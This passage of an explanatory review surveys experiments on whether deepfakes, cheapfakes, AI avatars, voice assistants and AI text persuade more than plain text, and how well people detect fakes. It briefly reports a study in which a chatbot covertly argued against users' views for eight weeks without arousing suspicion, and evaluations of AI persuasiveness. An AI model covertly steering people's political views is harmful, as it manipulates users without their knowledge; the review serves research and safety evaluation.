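*How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports two online experiments, with 874 and 733 participants. Edited videos were no more credible than misinformation in text or with a still image. In every format, the false messages could still lower support for the politician they attacked. Endorsement by other users did help cheapfakes mislead people. A developer who studied only the video file would miss this influence, because the endorsement appears next to the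 video.

*Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) found the same in two experiments with anti-immigration messages. Neither cheapfakes nor AI-made videos were more credible or believable than the same misinformation in writing. Counting these experiments, the evidence against a general advantage for video comes from more people than the evidence for it from India. But comparisons between groups of a few hundred people can miss an effect of 0.1 SD.

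A video can still do harm when people find it hard to believe. Weikmann and colleagues showed 802 people in Austria a post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw an authentic clip of her speaking about the importance of Christian values, with an accurate caption. Another saw the same clip with a false caption saying she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. A third saw the false caption with a cheapfake, in which the researchers had added sound from other interviews where she spoke of welcoming Christian refugees. A fourth saw a deepfake.

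| What the group saw | Credibility of the post (1–7) | Belief that she favours Christian refugees (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 |
| Authentic clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Cheapfake, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 |

People rated the cheapfake as less credible than the authentic post, by 0.31 SD. But people who had seen the cheapfake believed more strongly that von der Leyen wanted to give preference to Christian refugees, by 0.44 SD. Weikmann and colleagues compare this with fiction, which can shape people's beliefs even though they know it is invented.

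It is unclear how much of this was due to the video, because no group read the claim without one. About half of the rise in false belief (0.40 of 0.78 points) also appeared when the false caption accompanied the authentic clip, although that difference could have been due to chance. The caption might have had the same effect without a clip. Viewers of the cheapfake also heard her own voice speak of welcoming Christian refugees, which is some evidence for the belief, though not for the claim that she wanted only them.

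### Believing a video without agreeing with it

The largest experiments show why the questions researchers ask matter. In 2021, Wittenberg and colleagues surveyed 7,609 Americans using 72 video clips. One study had 4,266 participants and used 48 professionally made political advertisements on topics such as climate change, healthcare and the minimum wage. The other had 3,343 participants and used 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19, including a clip of Donald Trump discussing testing and a handwashing demonstration.

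For each of three or four messages, each person was randomly assigned to watch a video, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcript included every spoken word and described the important things on screen. A video usually contains more information than a short text, so people who believed a two-minute video more than a headline might simply have learned more from it. With a full transcript, any difference should come from the form of the message and not its content.

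Participants in the video and transcript groups rated how sure they were that the events had happened. For a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, the question was whether he had said that public colleges should be free. Everyone also rated how much they agreed that public colleges should be free.

| Outcome | Video compared with transcript, political adverts | Video compared with transcript, COVID-19 videos |
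|---|---|---|
| Believability | 0.26 SD | 0.28 SD |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Willingness to share | 0.08 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 SD | 0.01 SD |

If the answers follow a bell curve, the average viewer of a political advert was surer that the event had happened than about 60% of transcript readers, and agreed with the message more than about 53% of them. The samples were large, so the margins of error are narrow. The true effect on agreement is very unlikely to exceed 0.16 standard deviations, and the effect on believability is very unlikely to be below 0.23.

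For every message, the clip's advantage was larger in believability than in agreement, and the largest advantage in agreement was smaller than the smallest advantage in believability. This pattern did not differ consistently by age, party, political knowledge, digital literacy or tendency to reflect before answering. Political and non-political clips about COVID-19 also gave similar results.

Video changed opinions, even though its advantage over text was small. In the advert study, people who read a transcript moved 0.07 SD towards the message compared with people who received nothing. People who watched the video moved a further 0.08 SD, or about 0.15 SD in total. About half of the video's effect therefore came from information that was also in the transcript, and the other half from the video form. In the COVID-19 study, the transcript moved people by 0.14 SD and the video added 0.11 SD,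 so the form accounted for somewhat less than half.

Wittenberg and colleagues think their comparison may exaggerate the advantage of video, because few people try to persuade others with a transcript. A good newspaper column might change more minds than the transcript of an advert, which would narrow the gap. But the experiment could also understate video's advantage, because everyone had to pay attention to what they received, whereas in a social media feed video might attract more attention than text.

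The clips were also authentic. Sanders really had called for free college, so a viewer who was surer of it was closer to the truth. It is also sensible to trust video more than a transcript, because anybody can type a transcript, but until recently it was hard to fake convincing footage of a senator. The danger is that people might trust fake footage just as much, but an experiment with authentic clips can't show that they do. Wittenberg and colleagues call for further work on whether the believability result holds for misinformation.

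Older research suggests that pictures may influence what people intend to do as well as what they believe about events. *A clearer picture* tested images and text from news about war and conflict. When people saw both, the text shaped their opinions and the image shaped what they intended to do, even if the two conveyed different messages. The study used news rather than misinformation, but a survey that asked only about opinions would have missed the effect of the images.

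### Why the findings differ

The studies differ in more than their results.

| Study | What people compared with text | Number of topics or messages | What they judged | Advantage over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hameleers and colleagues | The same text with a still image | 2 topics | Credibility | Slight, for one topic |
| *The Alternative Truth Kept Hidden From Us* | The same text with a still image | 2 false tweets | Credibility | None found |
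| Sundar and colleagues | A viral video of the same story | 3 false stories | Credibility | About 0.4 SD |
| Hameleers | An edited political video | An anti-immigration message | Credibility and believability | None found |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | An authentic video of the same content | 72 clips | Believability | 0.26 and 0.28 SD |

The results differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants whether an event had happened, and footage of a speech is good evidence that someone gave it. The experiments on false tweets asked whether the message was accurate. But the different outcomes can't explain everything, because Sundar and colleagues found a difference in the credibility of the story itself, and Hameleers found no difference even in believability.

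It may matter more whether the picture seems to prove the claim. The rice video appears to show plastic turning into rice, as the story alleges. A photograph of a burning forest shows that there was a fire but not what started it. This would explain why perceived diagnosticity mattered in *Media Modalities and the Spread of Fake News*, and why video had an effect there while a still image did not. It would also mean that the most dangerous clips are those that seem to show the disputed event, and that an average over all images and videos is a poor measure of their effect. For now this is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to pair the same false claim with different pictures, some that seem to prove it and some that only illustrate it.

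The written version matters for the same reason. A text can state that Kejriwal was drunk, but someone who hears him slur his words can conclude that for themselves. A text that described the slurring in detail would be a fairer comparison. Wittenberg and colleagues wrote such descriptions and still found that video was more believable, so missing information is unlikely to explain all of video's advantage, though it could explain some of the larger effect in India.

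People may also react to the contrast between formats. In the American experiments, the same person could watch one message and read the next, which might make the transcript seem flimsy beside the video. In the climate experiment, each person saw only tweets with images or only tweets without them. Newman's photographs lost their effect when people saw only one format, so the design alone could have hidden an advantage that images have in a mixed feed. The Indian result doesn't fit this explanation, because each participant saw only one version of one story and video was still believed more.

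Chance in the choice of messages could produce contradictory findings even if every experiment were perfectly run. Imagine that video adds 0.10 SD to credibility on average, but that the effect varies between messages with a standard deviation of 0.15. If a researcher picks messages at random and tests each on an unlimited number of people, the result will usually (95% of the time) fall within

0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.15 ÷ √(number of messages)

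With two messages, this range runs from −0.11 to 0.31 SD, so one team could find that video backfires and another that it has a substantial effect, and both would be right about their own messages. Testing more messages solves this problem, but recruiting more people does not. With 72 messages, the range narrows to 0.07 to 0.13 SD.

It is unclear whether effects vary this much. Wittenberg and colleagues found them fairly stable across their clips, although their statistical method pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Studies of misinformation suggest more variation between topics. Hameleers and colleagues found an effect for misinformation about refugees but not about school shootings. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026), which also tested AI-generated images, found no difference between modalities for the disappearance of flight MH370 but a different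 pattern for the invasion of Ukraine.

Finally, the videos differed in quality. Weikmann and colleagues' cheapfake was less credible than the authentic post, possibly because viewers noticed the editing, though its false caption may also have made them doubt it. If the video form raised credibility by 0.3 SD and visible editing lowered it by 0.3 SD, the two effects would cancel out and a comparison with text would show no difference. Experiments with home-made cheapfakes may therefore understate what a skilful forger could achieve. Sundar and colleagues took their stories from videos that had already spread widely in India and wrote the text versions afterwards. Stories that go viral as videos are likely to suit video well, so their result may overstate how much video adds to the credibility of a typical rumour.

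## Does AI-made video, imagery or speech persuade more than text?

In most experiments so far, AI-made video, images and speech have persuaded people about as much as text with a similar message. One exception is a 2026 trial in which talking avatars influenced people's choices in a simulated shop more than a text chatbot did, though an avatar without a special persona changed their attitudes no more than the chatbot. Researchers have run few direct comparisons, and several used fakes from 2020 or 2023, when the tools were much weaker than in late 2026.

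### The same story as video, audio and text

The largest direct comparison used an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made the deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. In autumn 2020 they surveyed 5,724 Americans, who saw a Facebook-like news feed of real stories about the candidates. Some feeds also contained the scandal as a deepfake video, an audio recording, text or an acted skit. Other feeds contained an ordinary attack advert or only the real stories.

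The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 950 people, and the margin of error on the difference between any two is a little over 4 percentage points, or about 0.1 SD. Video is therefore unlikely to have a large advantage, at least for this scandal and this deepfake. The video had no advantage even though the text version was only a headline.

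The deepfake also made people think worse of Warren, but only slightly more than the audio and text did, and the difference could be due to chance. The deepfake was not significantly more damaging than the attack advert either. Lucas thinks partisanship explains the pattern, since people were more likely to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own party, whatever evidence came with it.

International relations researchers often give survey participants a written scenario, such as a foreign crisis, and ask what their government should do. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested whether a realistic AI-generated video would work better. Participants received the scenario as a video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text without images or a short text.

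The researchers expected the video to produce the strongest feelings and the largest changes in policy preferences, but it did neither. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three long versions had more effect than the short text on every measure except attentiveness. If the researchers had compared the video only with the short text, they would have found a clear advantage for video and might have attributed it to the moving pictures, even though a longer text would have worked just as well.

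The scenario was not misinformation, and nobody tried to pass the video off as real footage, so the experiment shows little about the effect of a convincing fake. It does suggest that the vividness of AI video isn't enough to make a message more persuasive.

Hameleers and van der Meer compared text with AI images and with real video taken out of context, but not with AI video. In December 2023, they showed 982 Americans mocked-up news articles on two topics. Some falsely claimed that a missile had struck flight MH370, the airliner that disappeared in 2014. Others reported an invented peace deal between Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. For MH370, participants found the three versions equally credible. For the peace deal, they found the article with video more credible than the text version and were more willing to engage with it. Video had a smaller advantage over the AI image, which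 did little better than text on either topic.

Every participant saw both topics, so differences between people can't explain why the results differed, but the availability of footage might. Real clips of Putin and Zelenskyy exist, and a false caption can make them look like evidence of a deal, whereas no one has footage of a missile hitting MH370. A forger would have had trouble producing any in 2023, but a current video generator might make such a clip from a short description. If so, AI video could have its greatest effect on stories that lack suitable real footage, which this experiment could not test.

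The null result for MH370 also does not rule out a modest effect. The study had nine groups, including three control groups, so each modality had about 220 people if the groups were equal in size. A comparison that small would often miss a difference of 0.2 SD. Fact-checks reduced credibility about as much for images and video as for text.

### False beliefs from a deepfake that looked fake

A deepfake can change what people believe even if they do not find it credible. In the Austrian experiment with clips of Ursula von der Leyen, one group watched a deepfake in which she said Christian refugees from Ukraine were particularly welcome. Weikmann and colleagues, who ran the survey in April and May 2023, made the deepfake by hiring a voice imitator and using Reface, a smartphone app, to match von der Leyen's lips to the recording.

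People rated the deepfake post 0.63 SD less credible than the authentic post and 0.32 SD less credible than the cheapfake. (The paper gives the deepfake group's average as 2.37 out of 7, but all three of its confidence intervals imply 2.73, so two digits are probably swapped.) Yet compared with people who saw the authentic post, those who saw the deepfake believed 0.30 SD more strongly that von der Leyen wanted to favor Christian refugees, and they rated her integrity 0.30 SD lower. An evaluator who measured only credibility would have ranked the deepfake as the least harmful fake, although it was the only one that significantly damaged her reputation.

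Weikmann and colleagues suggest that people remembered seeing and hearing her say the words, and that this memory outweighed their doubts about the source. They also mention the sleeper effect, in which people gradually forget that a message came from an unreliable source but remember what it said. Forgetting is unlikely to be the reason here, though, because people answered the questions immediately.

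Another possibility is that some participants were reporting what the post had said, because the question about von der Leyen's views closely resembled an earlier question about the post's content. The false belief was also narrow, since the researchers found no difference between the groups on three broader false claims, such as whether EU rules give special benefits to refugees from Christian countries. The change in belief did not depend on trust in the post, since credibility ratings did not statistically explain it.

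This effect may not be unique to video, because text can also influence people's thinking even when they doubt its source. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found that a misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning regardless of which source the researchers gave for it.

The quality of a deepfake also matters. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that distorted pictures and sound and typical deepfake flaws can make a video less credible. Weikmann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which high-quality deepfakes were as credible as authentic video, and they acknowledge that a better deepfake in their own study might have created an even stronger false belief. They also cite research on health deepfakes suggesting that the visual form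 itself contributed to false beliefs.

### Talking avatars and voice assistants

AI systems can also persuade people by talking with them. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to discuss sustainable shopping with one of four talking avatars or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were an ordinary woman with no name or special expertise, a beluga whale, and animated likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. Each conversation lasted at least five minutes.

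Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products in each of four categories, such as shampoo. The two products had the same price, but one had less packaging. Participants didn't buy or receive anything. They also answered questions about their environmental attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Conversation partner | Products with less packaging (0–4), compared with no conversation | Environmental attitudes (1–7), compared with no conversation |
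|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Avatar of an ordinary woman | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| Avatar of Emma Watson | +0.48 | +0.14 |
| Avatar of Greta Thunberg | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Avatar of a beluga whale | +0.49 | +0.36 |

The fairest comparison is between the ordinary-woman avatar and the text chatbot, because both used the same facts and similar instructions. People who talked to the avatar chose 0.40 more of the products with less packaging (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). The difference in attitudes was only 0.11 points and could be due to chance. None of the conversations significantly changed people's support for climate policy or their willingness to donate or share climate information.

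This is the best evidence so far that a face and a voice can make an AI system more persuasive, though only on one outcome. It is unclear which feature was responsible, because the avatar group saw a face, heard a voice and replied by speaking, while the other group read and typed. People usually speak faster than they type, so the avatar conversations may also have included more information in five minutes.

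The text chatbot was also a weak comparison. It had no measurable effect on product choice, perhaps because it was instructed to keep the conversation neutral. Apart from one comparison with refill packs, it gave figures only when asked. A chatbot that tried to persuade people might have matched the avatar.

The choice of character affected attitudes more than adding a face and voice did. The beluga, which described what was happening to its Arctic home, changed attitudes by 0.31 points more than the ordinary woman did, although both were talking avatars. When 287 participants returned about two months later, only the beluga group still chose significantly more reduced-packaging products than the group that had no conversation. Some participants had talked to their avatar again in the meantime, so this doesn't show that the effect of a single conversation lasts that long.

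Other trials have found no advantage for speech or avatars, but they were small or measured a different outcome. In *Future You* (2025), people talked with an AI-generated version of their future selves by text, by voice or through an avatar. All three versions made them more hopeful, by 0.33 to 0.37 points, and none was clearly better than the others. Judging by the reported statistics, the text and voice groups each had only about 23 people, so the trial could have missed even a fairly large difference. Feeling more hopeful about the future is also quite different from changing one's mind about a political claim.

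*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that AI changed people's opinions more when it tried to persuade them than when it did not, in both text and audio conversations. This shows that AI speech can persuade, but not whether it persuades more or less than text. With only 24 people in the audio group and 32 in the closest text group, a comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.5 standard deviations. The audio group also saw a transcript, so reading it could have persuaded them.

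*The Sound of Persuasion* describes a much larger experiment, in which 4,300 people had phone conversations about politics with lifelike AI agents. The researchers randomly gave the agents a male or female voice, which made no overall difference to how persuasive they were. They kept the agents' instructions the same, which is a good way to isolate one feature of speech. The same method could isolate the effect of speech itself if another group had the conversation in writing.

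### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o and what came after

In 2024, OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the company classified the model's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as marginally medium risk, using thresholds set in advance.

For text, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but did better in three of twelve comparisons. For voice, OpenAI compared AI audio clips with human ones, and spoken AI conversations with conversations between people. DT Next's *Latest AI model poses medium risk for political persuasion via text* reports that the AI clips changed opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations 65%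 as much as the human ones.

OpenAI compared AI speech with human speech and AI text with human text, so these ratings don't show whether GPT-4o was more persuasive in speech or in writing. Suppose that a human recording changes opinions by 5 points on a 100-point scale and a human article by 2 points. AI speech at 78% of the human effect would then change opinions by 3.9 points, while AI text that matched the human article would change them by only 2. Speech would be almost twice as persuasive as text, despite its lower risk rating. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's percentages are compatible with them, and equally compatible with text being more persuasive.

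The largest studies since then have used text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which people discussed a political issue with an AI model or read a single message written by one. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Conversations changed agreement by 9.4 points on average and static messages by about 6.1, according to *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*. Text conversations with GPT-4o changed it by nearly 12 points, and arguments full of facts and evidence were the most persuasive.

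By 2026, AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and elite competitive debaters argue for political positions in online chats. The debaters, who included four world champions, had time to prepare and cash bonuses for doing well. The debaters changed opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models changed them by 4.6 points more. OpenAI's 2024 finding that AI was no more persuasive than people is therefore out of date for text. It may also be out of date for speech, but text experiments can't settle that.

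The reason for the AI's success may matter for speech. The AI wrote 294 words per reply on average, with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its estimated advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a voice assistant would take almost two minutes to say 294 words, and most people would interrupt before the end. If AI text persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, a voice assistant might lose some of that advantage. But a pleasant or familiar voice could make up for it, and listeners might find it harder to walk away from a conversation than to close a chat window. Researchers could test this by giving a text chatbot and a voice assistant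 the same word limit and comparing both with an unrestricted chatbot.

All of these effects may be smaller in daily life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot. For eight weeks, it argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. This changed their attitudes by 0.034 SD. A single, openly persuasive conversation in a survey changed attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The two situations differed in several ways, including how directly the chatbot argued, but the gap is far larger than most of the differences researchers have found between video and text. Developers who want to predict real harm may therefore learn more from studying how people come across a message than from comparing modalities in a survey.

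### Why the meta-analyses do not settle the question

In 2026, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, published a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-generated misinformation. It combines 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. More recent studies report that people find AI-generated text more accurate and credible, while scepticism about deepfakes and other visual misinformation has grown.

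Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work with the IPIE, go further in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, arguing that text is the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI.

The trends alone do not support this. If, for example, the average credibility of AI text rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7 over several years while that of deepfakes fell from 5.0 to 4.5, people would still find deepfakes more credible. To compare their current effects, researchers need to know the levels as well as the direction of change.

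A change between earlier and later studies also has many possible causes. For example, a 2021 study of a politician's deepfake and a 2025 study of a false health article would differ in topic, participants and questions as well as modality. Experiments like the one on Warren avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same story. A meta-analysis of only 60 effects, some of which concern countermeasures, has little data for separating the influence of modality from other differences between studies.

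Valenzuela and Herasimenka also write that people now often find false AI-generated text more credible than truthful information. This result is worrying, but it compares false content with true content, not text with video. Their effect sizes, 0.17 to 0.43 SD, measure how much less credible misinformation became when people received corrective information beforehand, such as an explanation that AI systems make errors.

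They expect text to be more dangerous than the meta-analysis suggests, because most experiments used static text and chatbots seem to be more persuasive. But avatars and voice assistants can also hold conversations, so any added persuasiveness from conversation is a reason to worry about interactive AI in every modality.

The growing scepticism about visuals may partly reflect the age of the fakes. Valenzuela and Herasimenka illustrate this scepticism with seven-fingered hands and "Shrimp Jesus", a much-mocked kind of AI image. Early image generators often made such mistakes, and people who learned to distrust crude pictures may still trust better ones. In the direct comparisons above, the Warren deepfake dates from 2020 and the AI images of MH370 and Ukraine from 2023. Peer review takes time, so a meta-analysis of trials published by early 2026 probably includes few fakes made with the newest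 video generators. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that the technology often changes before a study appears. Their article opens with a former French ambassador who shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in March 2026.

In an earlier meta-analysis, *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, Kang and Valadez (2025) combined 24 experiments on deepfakes, with 20,685 participants from ten countries. They found that deepfakes heightened people's emotions, and that the effects on credibility and willingness to share depended on media literacy. These results don't show whether deepfakes affect people more than text does, and the stronger emotions might come from the alarming story a deepfake tells. In the experiment by Hameleers and van der Meer, emotional reactions did not differ between text, AI images and video, and in *Let's Get Reel* the AI video did not produce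 the strongest feelings.

Experts still tend to worry most about video. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) surveyed 54 of them on how threatening they found different kinds of AI-generated disinformation. Video deepfakes averaged 6.19, audio 5.91, images 5.74 and text 5.57. For health, text rated higher than video (5.80 versus 5.13), possibly because health misinformation mostly reaches people in writing. The experts may have been thinking of fraud, harassment or how far a fake will spread, so their ratings don't contradict the experiments and aren't evidence that video persuades people more.

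### What a fair test would hold constant

To isolate the effect of modality, researchers would have to give every group the same message, which is difficult, especially in conversations. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between students and an AI system. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones, but covered a wider range of ideas. If a voice assistant changes more minds than a text chatbot, people may therefore have responded to different arguments. One remedy is to have the AI write every reply as text, with the same length limit, and then either display it or read it aloud.

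A comparison of video and text also has to keep the speaker and the amount of time the same. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which some people watched a video of a human advocate that lasted less than a minute, while others exchanged written messages with an AI model for up to 500 seconds. This is a sensible way to compare a chatbot with a campaign advert, but it can't show whether text persuades more than video, because the speaker, the length and the chance to reply differed too.

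Testing the effects of sound and picture separately would require four versions of the mayor's false announcement: a transcript, an audio recording, a silent video with subtitles and a video with sound. If the full video had more effect than the gains from the voice and the pictures added together, the combination itself would be responsible. None of the experiments above can show this. The Warren experiment came closest, but it had no silent version of its deepfake.

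The researchers should use fakes made with current tools and report how convincing they are. Including an authentic video of the same speaker would help. If viewers found the deepfake much less credible than the authentic clip, the fake's poor quality could explain a weak result. Testing many messages would show whether the result depends on the story, as it did with MH370 and Ukraine.

Such a test would need a lot of people, because the differences are likely to be small. For authentic videos, Wittenberg and colleagues found an advantage over transcripts of about 0.1 SD in agreement. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, is roughly

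15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here r is the correlation between people's attitudes before and after the message. If researchers measure attitudes only afterwards, r is zero, and detecting a difference of 0.08 SD takes about 2,450 people per group. If they also measure attitudes beforehand and r is 0.8, they need about 880 per group, or some 3,500 for all four versions. Detecting an equally large extra effect from the combination would take about twice as many people, because it combines the errors of four groups instead of two.

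Holding everything constant also makes a safety evaluation less like real misuse. Someone who wants to mislead people will not restrict a video to words that work equally well on paper, or slow a chatbot down to the speed of speech. A developer could therefore run a second test, in which skilled people get the same time and budget to make the most persuasive video, recording or text they can. If the videos were the most persuasive in this test but the modalities did equally well with identical scripts, video would be more dangerous because of what it lets a forger add, such as a fabricated scene that seems to prove the claim.

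## Do sound and picture make a fake easier to spot?

In the most thorough comparison so far, people spotted fakes more easily with sound and picture than in text, because many of the fake videos had poorly imitated voices or badly matched lips. But that comparison used deepfakes from 2023 and earlier, and in a 2026 test people missed almost half of the clips from newer video generators. Recognising a fake also doesn't stop it from influencing people, and people on guard against fakes doubt some authentic footage too.

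### More realism, and more that can go wrong

If a false report that the mayor has declared the tap water poisoned appears as text, readers can judge only its wording and plausibility. In an audio version, the voice also has to sound like the mayor's. A video needs a convincing face and council chamber and, if it has sound, lip movements that match the speech. Sound and video make a good fake more like a real recording, but they also give people more chances to notice flaws in a bad one.

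Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw in each of a fake video's wording, voice, picture and timing, and that these chances are independent. Someone who reads the transcript will catch 20% of fakes, and someone who watches the video with sound will catch 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Now suppose better software cuts the chance of noticing a flaw in the voice, picture or timing to 2% each. The reader still catches 20%, but the viewer now catches only 25%. The viewer's advantage has fallen from 39 percentage points to 5, and a viewer who notices nothing wrong may be surer than the reader that the mayor made the announcement.

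### How to measure discernment

Discernment is the ability to tell real content from fake. The number of fakes people catch is a poor measure of it, because someone who calls every clip fake will catch them all. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 fake clips and 100 real ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips called fake | 70 | 70 |
| Real clips called fake | 10 | 60 |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 160 | 110 |
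| Discernment (d′) | 1.81 | 0.27 |
| Leaning (c) | 0.38 | −0.39 |

Both catch 70 fakes, but Ben also doubts most of the real clips, so his verdict of "fake" is worth little. Researchers often separate discernment from leaning with two formulas:

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of real clips called fake)

c = −½ × [z(share of fakes called fake) + z(share of real clips called fake)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means someone can't tell real from fake at all. A positive c means they lean towards answering "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "fake".

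*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people recognise AI-generated posts. Their sensitivity (d′) was 2.83 for social media posts with text and visuals, but only 0.87 for posts with text alone. For someone with no bias towards either answer, these scores correspond to 92% and 67% correct answers. The most common reason people gave for calling a social media post AI-generated was a mismatch between its text and its picture, so the combination provided a clue. But many of the pictures came from Stable Diffusion, an early image generator, and people might have recognised those without any text.

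### Political speeches as text, sound and video

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 participants. In the first, 501 people judged 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. The researchers wrote the false speeches, hired voice actors to read them and used software to match the presidents' lips to the recordings. Each speech appeared at random as a transcript, audio or video, with or without sound and subtitles. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one.

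The third experiment, with 1,006 people, used fakes with better pictures and replaced the actors with synthetic voices trained on the presidents' speech. Participants got no feedback and did not know how many speeches were fake.

| Version of the speech | Correct answers, fakes with voice actors | Correct answers, better fakes with synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
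| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the words alone helped very little. Groh and colleagues conclude that people relied more on how something was said than on what was said. The voice was a strong clue when an actor imitated the president, but a much weaker one when software did. A second experiment, with 302 people, tested the effect of the voice more directly by pairing the same deepfakes with either an actor's voice or a synthetic one. Participants caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic voice.

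In the fourth experiment, the researchers took real speeches and replaced the president's voice in some of them with an actor's. When 206 people heard only the audio, they recognised the actor about 85% of the time and the real president 76% of the time. When they also saw authentic footage of the speech, they recognised the actor about 75% of the time and the president about 84%. The footage made participants more likely to believe any voice was real, including the actor's, while their overall accuracy stayed at about 80%. A fake with a near-perfect picture might therefore deceive people even if the voice is less convincing.

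People who aren't looking for fakes notice far fewer of them. In the fifth experiment, 200 people simply wrote down what came to mind after each speech. They voiced suspicion of 32% of the fake videos with sound, 13% of the fake audio clips and 7% of the fake transcripts, as well as about 6% of the real videos. Fakes were still easiest to spot on video, but about two-thirds of the fake videos raised no suspicion, even though participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item.

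These results may not apply to less famous speakers, because most participants had probably heard both presidents many times and could compare the voices with what they remembered. Barari and colleagues, who ran the experiment on the invented Elizabeth Warren scandal, also found no difference between text, audio and video when people sorted real political clips from fake ones. They used only 15 clips, though, so their result could depend on which clips they chose.

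### Newer video and voices

The deepfakes in these experiments altered what someone in existing footage appeared to say, whereas current generators can create the whole scene. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *DF26*. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged five-second clips without sound. Some of the fakes came from two collections of older-style deepfakes, made mainly by swapping or animating faces. The rest came from seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, and showed one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer.

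| Collection | Fake clips called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ (older style) | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 |
| DeepSpeak v2 (older style) | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 |
| DF26 (recent generators) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |

The same people judged all three collections and doubted real clips about equally often in each, so the drop is probably due to the fakes and not to more trusting viewers. The 52.6% is well above the 24% of real clips that these viewers called fake, so on average they still had some discernment. Shykula and colleagues call 52.6% barely above chance, but the 24% is a better baseline. Viewers had almost no discernment for clips that the open generator LTX 2.3 had made by animating a still from a real video, and called 25.2% of those fake.

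Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 47.5% of those from Veo 3.1. Of the seven generators, Grok Imagine ranked highest and HunyuanVideo 1.5 lowest for video without sound on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, yet viewers missed more than half of HunyuanVideo's clips. Each detection rate is uncertain by about nine percentage points, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A generator's overall quality is therefore a poor guide to how well its fakes deceive people.

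People were similarly poor at telling real from fake in two other experiments. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 Americans everyday scenes, some real and some made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.66, and they had almost no bias toward answering "real" or "fake". In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people were right 60% of the time.

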